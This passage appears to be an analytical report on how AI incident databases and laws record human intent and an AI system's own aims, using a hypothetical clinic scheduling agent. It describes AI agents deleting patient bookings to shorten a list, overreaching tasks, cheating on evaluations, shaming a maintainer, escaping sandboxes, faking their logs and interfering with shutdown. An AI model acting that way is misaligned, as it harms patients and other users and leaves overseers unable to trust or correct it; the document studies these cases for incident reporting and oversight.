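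GMF works well for a translation error. Nobody outside Facebook saw the training data, but the inference is plausible and the snippets show what it was based on. The labels leave out the mistake by the police, who arrested a man based on a machine translation, because GMF covers only technical causes.

The same steps would work poorly for the clinic's agent. Its goal label would be something like "Scheduling", and the similar incidents might include the Starbucks incident, in which the software did what the company wanted. An annotator who had the agent's log could ignore such precedents, but one who had only a news story would probably follow them.

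### What GMF means by a goal

The goal labels used in GMF are names of tasks. The most common are "Autonomous Driving" (37 incidents), "Face Recognition" (24) and "Chatbot" (18). Pittaras and McGregor describe the labels as recording what the system "was trying to achieve", and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known AI goal as one that the system almost certainly pursued. These descriptions can mislead, because taken literally they would cover the agent's short list.

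In all four clinic cases, the clinic deployed the agent to manage appointments, so the goal label would be the same. That label would be accurate, but it would not show whether the agent was serving that goal, failing at it or pursuing another.

Annotators rarely marked a goal as "potential", and even the most common potential goals have only one incident each. This suggests that they treated a system's goal as a plain fact about the product, namely its advertised task. They would have been uncertain much more often if they had been recording the ends that systems actually pursued.

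### Whether GMF has a label for an unwanted objective

A label for a misaligned goal would belong among the failure causes. The database's GMF page ranks the five most common labels for each modifier.

| Known failure cause | Incidents | Potential failure cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
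| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these names refers to a misaligned objective or to a system that gamed its score. The ranking omits less common labels, so a label of this kind could exist with at most 36 known and 15 potential uses. In its ordinary technical meaning, "Generalization Failure" covers any system that does worse on new cases than on its training data, such as a car that fails to recognise a cyclist in the rain, although the name sounds a little like goal misgeneralisation.

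Pittaras and McGregor were aware of the problem. Their paper begins with AI safety research, including work on inner misalignment (where a system learns a different objective from the one its training was meant to instil), and cites a classification of the ways optimising a measure can go wrong.

GMF also allows what the paper calls open tagging, which CSET's schemes do not. An annotator who finds no suitable label can create one by writing a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. For the clinic's agent, the name might be "Unwanted Objective" and the description "The system steered toward an outcome that its developers, deployers and users did not want". Of the schemes written for this database, only GMF would let an annotator add this category while coding, without revising the scheme.

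Open tagging can be slow and produce inconsistent labels. Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator was also writing new labels, compared with three to five minutes when the labels already existed, so an annotator in a hurry has a good reason to reuse an old one. Labels can also change over time. The paper's example has "Limited Training Data", whereas the database now shows "Limited Dataset", which may be the same label renamed. If two annotators invent different labels for the same problem, its incidents will be split between two counts.

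The modifiers "known" and "potential" would help with the evidence test if annotators used them strictly. For the clinic's agent, the log would justify "known". Logs from other clinics where the same model shortened lists in the same way might justify "potential". A news story about forty missing appointments would not be enough evidence for either modifier.

Annotators may apply the label "known" freely. In the initial trial, machine-learning researchers and engineers labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and gave each an average of 3.78 failure causes. Known and potential labels were about equally common overall. The annotators labelled almost all of the goals as known, so the share of known labels among technologies and failures must have been lower, roughly 39% by my calculation from the published averages.

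The ranking on the database's page, which covers far more incidents, is the reverse. The five most common known failure causes are used 232 times in total, and the five most common potential ones 110 times. The paper assumes that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, but labels as broad as "Generalization Failure" may be easy to assign with confidence.

Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as information, reasoning that people disagree most about incidents whose systems are opaque. That may be right for a translation model, but annotators could also disagree about a label like "Unwanted Objective" because they understand "objective" differently, and studying the incident more closely would not resolve that.

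### Which schemes annotators still apply

The AI Incident Database no longer lists CSETv0 among its applied taxonomies, although the page with its 100 incidents remains. CSETv1 is still listed, but its annotators have stopped. According to CSET's description of its public repository (CSET, 2023, since updated), they annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. Later events, including the break-in at Hugging Face and nearly everything the press has reported about AI agents, therefore have no CSETv1 codes. Finding no such cases when filtering by CSET's intent or autonomy fields is not evidence that none occurred.

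CSET did not intend the scheme to be permanent. According to Paeth and colleagues, it was meant to illustrate what annotators could do with incidents in general, not to solve the database's own annotation problems. Part of it survives in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, where a language model now rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, ten of them from CSET's taxonomy.

GMF is still on the list and has a named maintainer, Pittaras. It covered about a quarter of the database in 2024, and the database has since roughly doubled in size. The other scheme on the list is the MIT classification, which is coded automatically.

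The database's editors have also developed their own vocabulary. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) suggests that editors distinguish misuse, failure and security. It treats these as "lenses" that can overlap, rather than fields with one value each. A failure occurs when a system does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", or harmfully omits something. Like CSETv0's "Specification", this definition covers the agent's deletions and the misread date equally well.

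The guide's tag for AI agent systems is more useful. Editors apply it when the evidence shows that a system took consequential actions in several steps, through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools is not enough, nor is a company's description of its product as an "agent". Editors are also supposed to describe the authority that the system exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages. A researcher could use this tag to find most of the incidents in which a system was at least in a position to act on a goal, including those that CSET's annotators did not annotate. The researcher would still have to determine whose goal it was from the attached reports, because Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of an incident's description.

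## Deciding whether a record should attribute an aim to the AI system

Atherton and McGregor advise keeping interpretations of intent out of an incident's description, but anyone who adds a field for intent still needs a rule for filling it in. CSETv0 records only what the people responsible expected, and the MIT definition does not specify whose goal counts. A new field could record only human intent, as CSETv0 does. Coders could instead attribute an aim to the AI system where the evidence supports it, or record the system's conduct and leave its aim unspecified.

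### Recording only what people intended

The most developed case for leaving AI systems out of an intent field comes from law. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that liability often depends on intention, which current AI programs lack in the human sense, so a company might escape liability by letting a program act for it. They propose holding the people and companies behind the program to objective standards such as reasonable care. Under their proposal, if a language model invents a criminal record for a real person, a court would examine whether the designers were negligent, as with any defective product, rather than what the model meant.

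For incident records, this suggests coding who took which risk. Naming the system as the party with an aim could draw attention away from the developer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, predicts that developers will claim they could not foresee a harm because its causal pathway was novel or obscure, and argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. A public database entry that attributed the harm to the AI system's own intentions would help a developer make that claim.

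Coders may also see intentions too easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that people readily attribute agency even to very simple non-human stimuli that behave in suggestive ways. An AI agent that writes its log in the first person is far more suggestive than these stimuli.

Where a rule requires an intention, however, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption works for compensation but badly for diagnosis. Missed treatment is a foreseeable consequence of both deleting a patient's booking and moving it to a past date, so it would count as intended whether the clinic agent was pursuing a short list or had misread 03/04.

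### Attributing an aim where the evidence supports it

If a record cannot attribute an aim to the AI system, a case where the system pursued an unwanted goal falls into the same category as one where it misread a date, whatever evidence the logs contain. Under CSETv0, both are recorded as an "accident".

A record can attribute an aim to the AI system without excusing anyone. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their position as separating a system's legal status from the question of who its conduct is attributed to, which could be developers, deployers, integrators or users. In the clinic case, a finding that the agent sought a short list would probably strengthen a claim against the vendor,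 because the vendor's training score rewarded short lists.

The field for human intent may also be empty for some incidents. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that AI agents now transact and publish without anyone approving each action, sometimes with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility.

A search designed to find unwanted goals can turn up cases that general databases miss. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in posts on X with screenshots of or links to conversations with AI systems. One language model discarded irrelevant posts and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents that scored at least 5 between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents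 rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

This total covers much more than misaligned goal pursuit. It includes conduct that was only covert or only contrary to someone's wishes, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence and minor behaviour. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the scoring model to choose "mundane error" when in doubt, so the rise is hard to attribute to careless coding, though wider use of AI agents could explain part of it.

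### The criticism of claims about scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences. When he analysed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, which suggested that he simply signed until he got what he wanted.

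Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory and exaggerates its interpretations. In a study of models that cheated at chess, for example, the researchers defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad moves. Other studies told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then offered it an unethical way to do so, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that a model's behavior in an invented scenario reveals its own goals, since an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

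When a tennis player calls a good serve out, only a pattern of such calls would distinguish cheating from a mistake. Anecdotes about an AI system's aims have the same problem, and so does an incident record, because it describes one event.

The later work answers some of these objections. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected cases from ordinary use and tried to exclude experiments, which largely answers the complaint about contrived scenarios. They could not establish how often the same systems behaved well, so the complaint about anecdotes remains. A system that is playing a role, like an actor, can still do real harm when it has access to a clinic's calendar. A record can attribute an aim to the deployed system (the model with its instructions and tools) during one event without implying that the model would have the same aim elsewhere.

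Some people would accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that letting the stakes affect how evidence is assessed encourages groupthink. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a single observed behaviour can justify monitoring, further investigation or incident reporting, but would not let researchers present it as proof of intent. Databases should likewise record uncertain cases and state how uncertain they are.

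### Recording conduct and leaving the aim open

Sources usually show what an AI system did, and a description of its conduct can remain true when the explanation changes. Gupta and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The original researchers interpreted this as self-preservation, but a follow-up investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. A record stating only that the models had interfered with the shutdown would have needed no correction. The scales of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also start from conduct.

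The drawback of recording only conduct is that the same conduct can serve different aims. "Deleted forty bookings" is accurate whether a clerk ordered the deletion or the agent wanted a shorter list, so a permanent rule against recording aims would discard any information in the log about which it was. It makes more sense to leave the aim open by default and fill it in when someone can produce evidence of one.

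### Testing for an aim by changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This gives "aim" a meaning that someone could check without deciding whether the system has a mind. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

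In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this and changes direction, the cheese was its reason for going right.

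*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related test for which outcomes an agent intended. An agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

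Suppose a short list is worth 10 points to the clinic's agent, and the effort of deleting the bookings takes away 1 point. Deleting them gives the agent 9 points, and leaving them alone gives it 0.

| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Value of leaving the bookings alone | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The list is short | 10, more than 9 | Yes |
| The bookings disappear, which shortens the list | 10, more than 9 | Yes, as a means |
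| Patients miss treatment, but the list stays long | 0, less than 9 | No |

The agent did not intend the harm, so a field recording whether the AI system intended it would be marked "no" in a clear case of misaligned goal pursuit. The field instead has to record what the system was aiming at and whether anyone responsible wanted that.

The scores are invented and could not be measured in a real agent, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to an earlier experiment with agents trained to play the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course.

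In the clinic case, an investigator could run a copy of the agent on a simulated calendar and change one thing at a time. The agent with the capability error has misread an instruction to clear out old entries.

| Change in the simulation | Agent seeking a short list | Agent obeying the clerk | Agent that misread the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiting list reads zero whatever the agent does | Stops deleting | Still deletes | Still deletes |
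| The clerk's order is absent | No change, as there was no order | Stops deleting | No change, as there was no order |
| The instruction specifies which entries are old | Still deletes | Still deletes | Deletes only old entries |

The investigator can't tell all three agents apart with a single change. The agent that obeys the clerk also aims at the deletions, so the investigator needs to remove the clerk's order to find out whether the aim came from the clerk or the agent.

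The test can mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. More likely, as Ward and colleagues suggest, the added sentence either revealed what the text was about or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the more general problem that changes of context easily alter what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

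A system may also be unable to adapt. Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a trained system as an agent if its behaviour is fixed after training, although they do count the system together with its training process. If the clinic's agent kept deleting bookings after the list had reached zero, it might be repeating a fixed habit that training had rewarded. The deletions would then be evidence about the vendor's training, but not of an aim in the deployed agent.

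### What each kind of source can establish

A news report almost never provides enough evidence to pass these tests, because it describes what happened and not what would have happened under other conditions. It can still provide some useful evidence, such as a quoted instruction from a user or a statement that the developer reproduced the event.

A transcript is better evidence of what a system did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a shared link to a conversation cannot be doctored, unlike a screenshot. But a transcript records only one run, and any reasoning in it is an unreliable guide to the system's aim. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models used a hint to answer questions but mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. The line in the clinic agent's log about the quickest way to shorten the list is therefore strong grounds for suspecting that aim, but not proof of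 it. If the log had no such line, that would prove very little.

Additional documents can help rule out some explanations. The highest-scoring incident in the collection, at 8 out of 9, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. The instructions make misuse less likely if the owner was honest, but they do not show what the agent would have done under different conditions.

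Coders can agree reasonably well on transcripts. Two experts scored 52 posts with the rubric that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). The sample deliberately included clear examples of each behaviour and posts with none, so agreement on borderline cases is probably lower.

Normally, only the developer or an outside investigator with the same access could rerun the agent under changed conditions. They would need to repeat the runs because outputs vary by chance, and the model may still behave differently if it detects a test. Reading the model's internal activations is not yet a good substitute. Gupta and colleagues found that two published deception probes often flagged honest text, such as sarcasm and translations of deceptive lines, as deceptive. This is a problem for Shah and colleagues' wide sense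 of "knowingly", which relies on what a probe could detect. The developer also decides what to publish, and it may benefit more from reporting a simple error than an unwanted goal.

### Two fields, each with a grade of evidence

A record could keep human intent and the system's apparent aim in separate fields. The word "apparent" leaves open whether the system has anything like human intentions. The values for human intent could be "wanted the harm", "expected it", "neither" and "not determined". The values for the system's aim could be "an aim that people set", "an aim that nobody responsible wanted" and "not determined", with a short description of the aim.

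Each field would also need a grade for how well the evidence supports the recorded intent or aim. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes and why the behaviour occurs. The grade need not cover harm, because other fields in an incident record already do. Three grades would be enough: "claimed" when someone has asserted the intent or aim, "documented" when logs, messages or instructions support it, and "tested" when it has held up after a deliberate check of other explanations. For a system, that check means repeated runs under changed conditions, and for a person it could be a court's finding.

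| Clinic case and evidence | Human intent | System's apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, after the vendor's repeated runs | Neither (documented) | Unwanted end: a short list (tested) |
| Short list, with only the log | Neither (documented) | Unwanted end: a short list (documented) |
| Clerk's order, with the message | Wanted the harm (documented) | End that a person set: deleting the bookings (documented) |
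| Misread date, with the log | Neither (documented) | End that people set: moving the patients (documented) |
| Any of these, with only a report of missing bookings | Not determined | Not determined |

The two fields do not separate a capability error from a product bug; that would need another field, for technical cause. They also need a rule about means, as the matplotlib case shows. The owner may well have wanted the agent to get its code accepted, so a coder who looked only at the final goal would enter an end that people set. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the necessary steps towards a goal are also intended. A coder who followed it could enter "pressuring the maintainer" as an unwanted end, graded "documented". For the owner's intent, the coder could enter "neither", graded "claimed" if the owner's account were the only evidence.

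## Using categories defined by what the system did

Transcripts and logs rarely show what an AI system was trying to do, but they often show whether it exceeded its assigned task, hid something from the people in charge of it or resisted their attempts to stop it. METR, an evaluation organisation, has built a public catalogue of such conduct. Legislators have also required reporting of some of this conduct, but with much higher thresholds than METR's.

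### How METR chooses its incidents

As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which an AI agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR began the collection for its Frontier Risk Report covering February and March 2026 and adds incidents as it finds them.

| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The cases it found most interesting in a quick review of cheating |
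| Public documents | 24 | Every individual incident with enough detail, after a search by an AI agent |
| Companies in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

The total is a poor measure of how often agents behave this way. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, and it kept 18 incidents. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models), and 13 of those concern one model, Mythos Preview. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes at least as much as how its models behave. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

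METR excludes evaluations that testers designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, but keeps incidents from ordinary capability tests. Suppose a tester gives the clinic's agent a simulated calendar and the agent deletes patients. METR could include the case if the tester was measuring scheduling skill, but not if the tester built the simulation to see whether the agent would delete patients. This rule avoids much of the complaint that researchers provoke the conduct they report. It also seems better than accepting only incidents from deployment, because it keeps the tests that come with good logs.

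### The scales for overreach and deception

METR scores every incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not meant to have. The deception scale covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to users or discouraging them from looking into a falsehood.

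Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then sets the exact score inside the tier. For overreach, it estimates how difficult a person would have found it to do what the agent did, and for deception, how difficult it would have been to detect the conduct reliably.

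Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if developers applied it. That conclusion may need revising because, according to the news site Mission Local, METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

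Unlike the OECD's scale from hazard to disaster, these scales do not depend on harm. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor gets the same score whether or not a night nurse repairs the damage. These scales are more useful to an engineer because the tier shows what kind of oversight would have been enough.

### The clinic cases on METR's scales

The clinic's four cases come apart better here than in any of the older schemes.

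| Clinic case | Overreach | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal pursuit | Yes, if the log shows that the agent knew the deletions went beyond its task | Only if the agent hid them |
| Misuse | None towards the clerk, who is the user | None towards the clerk |
| Capability error | None, because the agent did not know | None |
| Product bug | None | None |

METR's scheme passes the admission test for AI agents, including those that harm nobody. It also does well on separation, but there are three weak points.

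Overreach is judged against the user's intention. Suppose the vendor secretly builds the agent to drop patients who cost the clinic money. The agent then knowingly acts against its user, the clinic, and would score for overreach even though the aim is the vendor's. A coder would also need to consider the developer's intention.

The scales also capture unwanted means to a wanted end, so an agent that gets around a safeguard to finish its user's task can score as high as one with a goal of its own. Much of METR's material seems to be of the first kind, since its evaluation cases involve agents that cheated on tasks METR set. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a necessary means is also intended, so these cases arguably belong with misaligned goal pursuit. But it would be wrong to conclude that all 44 incidents involved agents with independent goals.

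The third weak point is the word "knowingly". METR asks what the agent knew, though not what it ultimately wanted, and this separates overreach from a mistake such as misreading a date. A transcript can support that judgement if the agent wrote down the user's restriction and then broke it. If the agent wrote nothing, the coder has to infer what it knew from what it did, which carries the same risk of error as inferring its aim.

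The evidence varies with the source. METR has the transcripts of its own evaluations, but public accounts often contain very limited information, which METR says makes grading harder.

The catalogue page gives no figure for how often two graders reach the same score. It links to an appendix to the Frontier Risk Report with the rubric, the prompts and each incident's score, so outsiders could measure agreement themselves. They should probably first test whether the choice of grader affects the scores, because seven of the incidents concern Claude Opus 4.7 itself. Running another company's model over the same 44 incidents would be inexpensive.

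### Narrower and broader conduct categories

Fewer and simpler categories may produce better agreement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses two categories for agents that write software. "Overselling" means the agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than the transcript suggests. "Monitor evasion" means it weakens oversight or review of its work. A language model judges each transcript against a rubric and answers yes or no for each behaviour. Because it reads a whole set of sessions, including those where nothing went wrong, the method can measure how often each behaviour occurs, which is not possible with METR's catalogue or an incident database.

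Categories defined by what the system did are worse at separating dishonest reports from capability errors. To find overselling, the judge compares the agent's statement with the record and does not have to decide what the agent believed. An agent that misunderstood a test result and reported success in good faith would still count.

Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* goes the other way, with seven indicators:

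- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation
- model and behaviour drift

Most of these categories describe conduct, but goal misgeneralisation describes a cause. It is very close to misaligned goal pursuit, but it excludes the clinic's agent because training rewarded the deletions themselves. Scheming would fit only if the agent had covertly pursued its goal of a short list.

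The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, which would be hard to apply to single incidents. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, while the description of level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. An isolated incident in which forty patients missed treatment would also involve measurable harm, so one coder could enter level 2 and another level 4. The levels work better as a judgement about the whole field at a given time, which seems to be their main purpose.

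### Conduct that California requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, which the law calls frontier models. A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | What else it requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
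| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour |

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the threshold for catastrophe as 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion of theft or damage. The law itself, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), links harm on this scale to particular conduct by the model, such as "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Another example is a cyberattack or crime that the model commits with no meaningful human intervention, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*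 (2025).

That second clause is the closest the law comes to describing a model that acts without a user's request, but it also covers models that follow one. If the clerk ordered the deletions and went home, the agent would be acting without human intervention but still on a human's instructions. Like CSET's autonomy levels, the clause concerns supervision and does not specify whose aim the model served.

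SB 53's deception clause is the only one of the four that does not require anyone to have been hurt. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", which describes conduct and, in "to subvert", a purpose. It excludes misuse, date errors and bugs fairly well. It also excludes the clinic's agent, even if the agent had lied to every receptionist, because the deceived party must be the developer. METR looks at conduct towards the user, so the same concealment could score high in its catalogue and not count under SB 53, or the reverse.

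The clause also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. A developer who finds that its model has altered a log must therefore judge how much this raises the risk of an event with fifty deaths. Two honest developers could easily disagree, and a developer with more to lose from a report has a reason to judge the risk small.

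At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the absence of death, injury or catastrophe as one reason and the law's exclusion of evaluations as another. The second reason is doubtful because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The harm thresholds are the likelier obstacle. The timing may also matter, since the hearing took place before METR reported the faked logs, which look like the first public evidence of the deception described in the fourth clause.

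### New York, Washington and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows wording close to California's. Catastrophic risks include autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." If the alert gives the law's exact wording, the definition is partly circular and will not help anyone decide whether a particular escape was serious enough. Developers will also have less time to decide. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists 15 days for California and 72 hours for New York, on a standard of reasonable belief.

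Two bills in the US Congress come closer to describing misaligned goal pursuit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines a loss-of-control scenario through a list of alternatives. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reproduce the definition in a report for Apollo Research. One alternative is a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", which is the most direct description of misaligned goal pursuit in these legal texts. But another is a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which can happen because it misread a date. A single code for the whole definition would therefore mix misaligned goal pursuit with ordinary errors. The bill would also have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, which is a different task from collecting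 reports of them.

According to PYMNTS, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would give companies seven days to notify the Department of Commerce of incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The bill's text, in Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also covers near misses in which a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. The night nurse who restores the bookings is that sort of luck, but the clause also requires a danger to national security or public safety, and a problem with a clinic's calendar is very unlikely to endanger either. The clause excludes near misses that the developer's own safeguards stopped, even though those cases would show which safeguards work.

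The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like the OECD's definition, this one depends on results, so it doesn't distinguish the clinic's agent from the broken script. A patient's death caused by either would qualify.

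The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models has much better vocabulary, defining loss of control as a risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's next sentence, which names misalignment with human intent, deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible sources. Providers have to assess and mitigate this risk in advance, but when deciding whether to report a particular event, they still have to work from the Act's list of harms.

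### Whether anyone filed a report in 2026

At least one company, OpenAI, has submitted an incident report to the European Commission. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this in September but did not say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The question came up because four researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems were using a German developers' wiki to store results and leave hints for later agents. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits there. In some cases they also tried to get around their own restrictions.

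The reports do not cover every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI did not formally report the separate "RubyGems" incident, although it was in contact with the Commission's AI Office. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Informal contact seems to be common. In TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the summer's security breaches before telling the public. Those conversations took place just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the lab incidents as the first test of those powers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident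 Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act but says future incidents may not be.

In California, developers and members of the public submit incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state is due to start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). Until the first summary appears, nobody outside the state government can tell whether anyone has submitted a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Even when the summaries appear, anonymised totals for four kinds of incident may not show which ones involved a model's own conduct.

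California is likely to change the definition. OpenAI has asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted by CalMatters). The recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The drafters of any new law will have to decide how minor a loss of control can be and still count.

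### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to answer that question of size. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain.
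- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is a threshold that the US government used in 2011 for a cyberattack of national importance, $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues place events on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

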